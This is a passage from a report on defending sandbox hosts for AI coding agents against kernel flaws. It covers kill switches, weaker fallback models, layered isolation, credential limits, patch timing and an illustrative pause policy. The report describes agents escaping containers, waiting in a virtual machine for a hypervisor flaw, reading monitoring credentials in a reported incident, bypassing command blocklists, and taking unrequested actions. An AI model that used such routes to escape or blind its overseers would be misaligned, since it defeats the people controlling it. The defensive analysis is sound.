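The main drawbacks are start-up time and the need for extra machines. Start-up time may become less of a problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a system called DeltaBox that saves and restores an agent's state in a few milliseconds by storing only what changed. But if a saved state includes a running kernel, restoring it also restores that kernel's flaws, so the company has to make new saved states after each kernel fix.

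A fresh container on an old host does not help, because it runs on the same kernel. On rented machines, the cloud provider usually patches the lowest layer, and the customer has to ask how long that takes.

### Pausing the agent or using a weaker model

A company can pause an agent before any fix exists, and an agent that isn't running can't build an exploit. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to have ways to interrupt or halt agents. Heaton (2026) reports in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* that the UK's interim guidance on agents also calls for a kill switch. A switch intended for a misbehaving agent works equally well when the kernel has a vulnerability and the agent has done nothing wrong.

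The switch has to be outside the sandbox, and somebody on duty must be allowed to use it. On 19 July, staff began to stop the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert at OpenAI. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that on 3 December CISA urged tighter access controls and "advance authorization", presumably so that staff can act without first looking for a manager.

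Pausing the agent for each of the assumed 12 relevant flaws a year would leave it idle for about 34 days a year if each fix took three days, and for more than half the year if each took 24. Pausing therefore suits companies that get fixes quickly or can tell which few flaws are dangerous.

Switching to a less capable model lets some work continue and increases the time the attacker needs to build an exploit. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview built 16 exploits for Firefox and Windows, and no other model built more than two. That difference is large enough for the switch to help for a week or two.

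Using a weaker model is still risky because each model had only three attempts per flaw, and an agent at work may have many more. The weaker model should also start in an empty sandbox, since it might otherwise find a half-finished exploit that the stronger model left behind. Using a better-behaved model of the same ability is a less certain precaution. Heaton reports that the NCSC tells companies not to rely on a model's built-in safety features.

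### Switching off the affected component

Many kernel flaws are in optional parts, such as an unusual network protocol. If the team switches off that part and the agent cannot switch it on again, the flaw is remediated without a patch. According to Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA*, BOD 26-04 counts isolating a machine, mitigating the flaw and uninstalling the software as remediation.

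*美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026), a report from Taiwan on the directive, adds that agencies can take the affected system off the internet. That is a sensible way to protect a web server, but on a sandbox host it keeps outsiders away while leaving the agent on the same machine as the flaw.

Switching off a component breaks any job that uses it, and core functions such as memory management can't be switched off. The team also has to know which component is at fault. Red Hat published its temporary measure for the October flaw only two days before its fixed kernels, so a customer that waited for instructions gained two days out of 17. Removing unneeded components in advance is safer. NCSC-NZ's *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* recommends disabling unused services and uninstalling unused applications, and an agent host usually needs fewer of both than a general-purpose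 server.

Configuring the agent's software to block certain commands is a much weaker protection than removing a component. Rashidi cites a study that tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public projects. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass.

### Sharing less code with the host

A small virtual machine or a substitute kernel such as gVisor reduces the number of flaws for which the clocks matter, but changes neither clock for a given flaw. If a change of sandbox cut the relevant flaws from 12 a year to 2, and each took 30 days to patch, the chance that at least one was unpatched at a given moment would fall from 63% to 15%.

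The figure of two in this example is a guess. Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark, so a company can't look up how many flaws a particular design would spare it. But a design that stops the agent from sending requests straight to the host's kernel clearly reduces exposure to most kernel flaws.

Virtual machines take more memory than containers, and a substitute kernel slows some programs and can't run others. These drawbacks are probably acceptable for a coding agent that mostly edits files and runs tests. Neither design protects against a flaw in the remaining shared code, and PwnEscape showed in October that such flaws exist.

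### Adding a second layer

The six-agency guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advises organisations to use several overlapping layers of security. A second layer helps a lot if it fails independently of the first, but it may add very little if both share a weakness.

Suppose each of two layers has an exploitable flaw 10% of the time. If the flaws occur independently, both layers are exploitable at once 1% of the time (10% × 10%).

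Now suppose some of those flaws are in code that both layers depend on, and that such a flaw is open 4% of the time. Each layer is still open 10% of the time in total. During the other 96%, separate flaws must then open each layer with probability x, where 0.04 + 0.96x = 0.10, so x = 0.0625. Both layers are open for

0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625² ≈ 4.4% of the time

| Time that a shared flaw opens both layers | Time that both are open | Days a year |
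|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 4 |
| 4% | 4.4% | 16 |
| 10% | 10% | 37 |

The last row describes a container inside another container on the same host. Both depend on the same kernel, so a flaw that gives an attacker control of that kernel defeats both. A container inside a virtual machine is better because the container depends on the virtual machine's own kernel and the virtual machine depends on the hypervisor. If the host and virtual machine run the same version of Linux, they still have many flaws in common. Using a substitute kernel inside the virtual machine reduces the code they share.

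Layers can also depend on each other through the people who maintain them. If one team patches two layers on the last Friday of each month, both are weakest the day before. If one administrator password controls both, an agent that finds it can get through them without exploiting a flaw. Monitoring also depends on the host if its credentials are stored there. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for the security monitoring tool.

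The 1% figure holds only if an agent needs flaws in both layers at the same moment to escape. But an agent that gets out of its container in March and stays in the virtual machine can wait until June for a flaw in the hypervisor. A second layer therefore works best if the whole virtual machine is deleted after each session, so that the agent can't wait there.

A coding tool's permission checks are another layer, but they also have flaws. Rashidi reports that contestants at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking competition, demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three coding agents that were targets: Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor.

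### Limiting what an escaped agent could reach

Keeping passwords, customer data and routes to other servers off a host limits the damage if an agent exploits a flaw before it is patched, though it doesn't change how fast the agent can exploit the flaw or how fast the company can patch it. The six-agency guidance recommends temporary credentials for high-impact actions and separate enclaves for high-risk agents, with no write access to logs. Heaton adds that the NCSC wants each agent to have its own identity, which lets a company revoke one agent's access without stopping the others.

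These limits also help with agents that are not trying to escape. Rashidi cites a measurement in which agents given realistic instructions took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%.

The controls must be on a different machine from the agent. Rashidi describes a system that checks every action against a policy before the agent carries it out. A strict policy reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero, assuming nobody had compromised the checking software. If that software runs on the sandbox host, an agent that takes over the host can compromise it too.

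Tight limits on access make an agent less useful. A coding agent may not be worth running if it can't read the main code repository or install a library, but that access also lets it reach valuable things legitimately, without any exploit. Limiting access reduces the damage from a kernel flaw, but a company can rarely eliminate it.

### The case against speed

Several of these options depend on installing updates quickly, but there are good reasons to wait. A new kernel may crash or slow down, and a team in a hurry may skip the test that would have revealed the problem. A malicious update also does the most harm to those who install it first. In 2024, someone planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used across Linux. The backdoor reached some test and fast-moving releases of Linux distributions, but an engineer noticed it before it reached most of the slower ones.

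Some evidence also suggests that patching speed matters less than it seems. For *Software Updates Strategies*, Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022) collected public reports on more than 350 campaigns by 86 advanced attack groups from 2008 to 2020. Of the 162 campaigns that exploited a software flaw, 119 used only flaws that were already public. The researchers then calculated, for five common Windows products including Office and Flash Player, how often an attack would have succeeded against companies with different updating habits.

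| Updating habit | Updates over 12 years | Attacks that succeed if the update came first | Attacks that succeed if the attack came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every update, at once | 360 | 22% | 58% |
| Every update, a month late | 357 | 58% | 64% |
| Only after a CVE, a month late | 44 | 61% | 67% |
| Every update, three months late | 350 | 72% | 75% |
| Only after a CVE, three months late | 44 | 74% | 76% |

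The table has two columns of results because the researchers often knew only the month of an event. When an update and an attack fell in the same month, they calculated the result both ways.

Their main finding is that a company that delays its updates by a month anyway can skip the 88% that don't fix a published flaw and run about the same risk. Skipping versions also avoids some that introduce new flaws.

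The benefit of immediate updating is less clear than the study's headline figures suggest, because its data are in whole months and can't show whether updates or attacks came first within a month. If updates came first, updating at once cut successful attacks from 58% to 22%, but if attacks came first, it cut them only from 64% to 58%. Even in the better case, 22% of attacks succeeded because no update was available in time.

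The percentages are the chances that an attack succeeds once attempted, so they describe an agent that is trying to get out better than the share of all CVEs that criminals exploit does. They fit poorly in other respects, because none of the five products is a server kernel and the attackers of that period did not have models that build exploits overnight. The 88% saving would also mostly disappear on Linux, because with about 20 kernel CVEs a day, nearly every new kernel fixes a published flaw. A company that waits for a CVE will also miss the fixes that never get one.

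Qualys reports that customers rolled back fewer than 0.1% of more than 40 million automatic patch installations over a year. Qualys sells the software that installs the patches, and it recommends this automation mainly for laptops and workstations, with staged rollouts for production servers. Its figure also isn't directly comparable with the old estimate that 18% of patches were faulty, because it counts installations rather than patches. A bad patch that a company withdraws after the first ten machines would barely affect the Qualys figure.

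The strongest argument against waiting is that a sandbox host is easier to restart than most production systems. Its jobs are usually disposable, and customers don't notice if it is down for ten minutes. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* recommends that boards accept more short outages and the occasional bad patch, and that they patch automatically where the risk of a bad patch is acceptably low or rollback is easy. This advice is for internet-facing services, but the reasoning fits disposable sandboxes even better. The argument is weaker for a host that has hundreds of customers' sandboxes or a job that has been running for two weeks.

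If the new kernel fails, the company can restore the old one for other work but should keep the agent off it, because the old kernel still has the flaw.

Because the libraries that a coding agent installs come from thousands of strangers, a company can make new versions wait for a week, which gives others time to notice a malicious update. It can still install kernel packages the same day, since one supplier builds and signs them. The wait should not apply to a library that is part of the sandbox itself.

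### What governments and AI developers advise

The main official guidance sets no time limit specifically for hosts that run agents. The nearest limits are for ordinary internal servers. Australian Signals Directorate (2025) allows one month to patch the operating system of a server that does not face the internet, or 48 hours in a high-threat environment if the supplier calls the flaw critical or a working exploit exists. A company could reasonably treat its agent hosts as a high-threat environment and assume that an exploit exists soon after each relevant fix. The 48-hour limit is still more than three times the median in the *Aftershock* study.

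The UK's general patch deadlines are shorter than one month. According to The Stack's *NCSC vuln management guide details why to update by default*, NCSC guidance from 2024 set five days for internet-facing systems, a week for operating systems and two weeks for internal systems, with less time when attacks are widespread. The guidance also advised testing and phased rollouts. SQ Magazine reports that the NCSC republished it as version 2.1 on 1 May 2026 and kept updating by default among its principles.

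Both countries put internet-facing systems first. In May, the NCSC warned of a coming "patch wave" and told organisations to start with devices at the edge of their networks and work inwards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. That is the right order against outside attackers, but it puts an internal sandbox host near the end of the queue. Under the Australian advice on AI-enabled attacks, organisations should also consider which other devices would benefit from timely patching, based on a risk assessment, so they could give the sandbox host a higher priority.

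Guidance on AI agents concentrates on controls other than patch deadlines. The six-agency document that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May covers isolation, monitoring and human approval at length. It also suggests interrupting long-running tasks and automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Its recommendations for operators set no deadline for patching the host. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the UK's August guidance also urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls. NIST's 2026 document on agent security is a request for information, so it sets no limits.

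AI developers have published more about the danger than about their own patching timetables. Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that monthly releases and rollouts over several weeks are no longer adequate, and they urge defenders to install patches faster. They don't say in the study how quickly Anthropic patches the hosts that run its agents. OpenAI describes new monitoring in its account of the July incidents, which could shorten the time an agent has after it starts to misbehave but does not fix a kernel flaw.

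### An illustrative policy for the opening case

In the opening case, a company runs a coding agent in a container on a Linux server and allows itself 30 days to install a kernel fix. The policy below illustrates how the company could replace that rule. The hours in it seem workable for a small team, but no study has tested them.

The clock starts when a fix or a description of the flaw becomes public, whichever comes first. The company does not wait for a CVE, a supplier's package or an entry in the KEV catalog. It also can't rely on routine scans for missing patches, since the Australian Signals Directorate (2011) recommends them only fortnightly for internal servers. A separate program, on a machine the coding agent can't read, monitors public changes to every component of the sandbox.

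The company applies most fixes by rebuilding its host every night from the newest packages. If it paused the agent for each of the 200 or so changes that Linux receives daily, the agent would never run. It therefore pauses the agent only if the affected code is active on the host and a program inside the container could use the flaw to gain access it should not have. If the engineer on duty can't decide within two hours, the company pauses the agent.

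**The first hours.**

| Time since the clock started | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Within 2 hours | The engineer on duty decides whether the flaw qualifies. If so, they stop all agent sessions from outside the sandbox and revoke the agent's credentials. No manager has to approve this. |
| 2 to 4 hours | The team checks whether it can switch off the affected component, and whether the supplier has released a package. |
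| 4 to 8 hours | The team tries the new kernel, or the old one without the component, on a spare host with a set of typical jobs. |
| 8 to 12 hours | If the jobs succeed, the team moves the server to the tested version and restarts it. |

The agent may run again only if one of three conditions is met. The first is that the fixed kernel is running, which the team confirms on the live machine rather than from the list of installed packages. The second is that the affected component is off and the agent cannot switch it on. The third is that the agent has moved to a sandbox that the flaw does not affect, such as a virtual machine on another host.

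In every case, someone checks the logs before the agent returns, starting from when the flaw became public, or earlier if it may have been known before then. If they find signs of an attempt to exploit it, the agent stays off until the company understands what happened. The agent always returns in a new container with new credentials.

If the supplier releases the package on the first of the month, the agent loses about a day's work. Under the old plan, it would have run for three weeks on a kernel with a published flaw. The policy can still fail, because the engineer has two hours to decide and the fastest browser exploit took a model less than an hour.

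A pause is hardest to manage when the patched package arrives late. Based on Red Hat's dates for the July kernel flaw, the pause would have lasted five to 13 days, depending on the version, unless the team could switch off the affected component or move the agent. For urgent work during the pause, the company could allow a much weaker model to run in one-hour sessions on a host with no stored secrets.

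A company that can't tolerate such pauses should put the container inside a virtual machine before the next flaw appears. It could then let the agent keep working for up to 48 hours while the team patches one layer, as long as the other layer has no known unpatched flaw and the two don't share the faulty code. If a flaw affects both layers, the two-hour rule applies.
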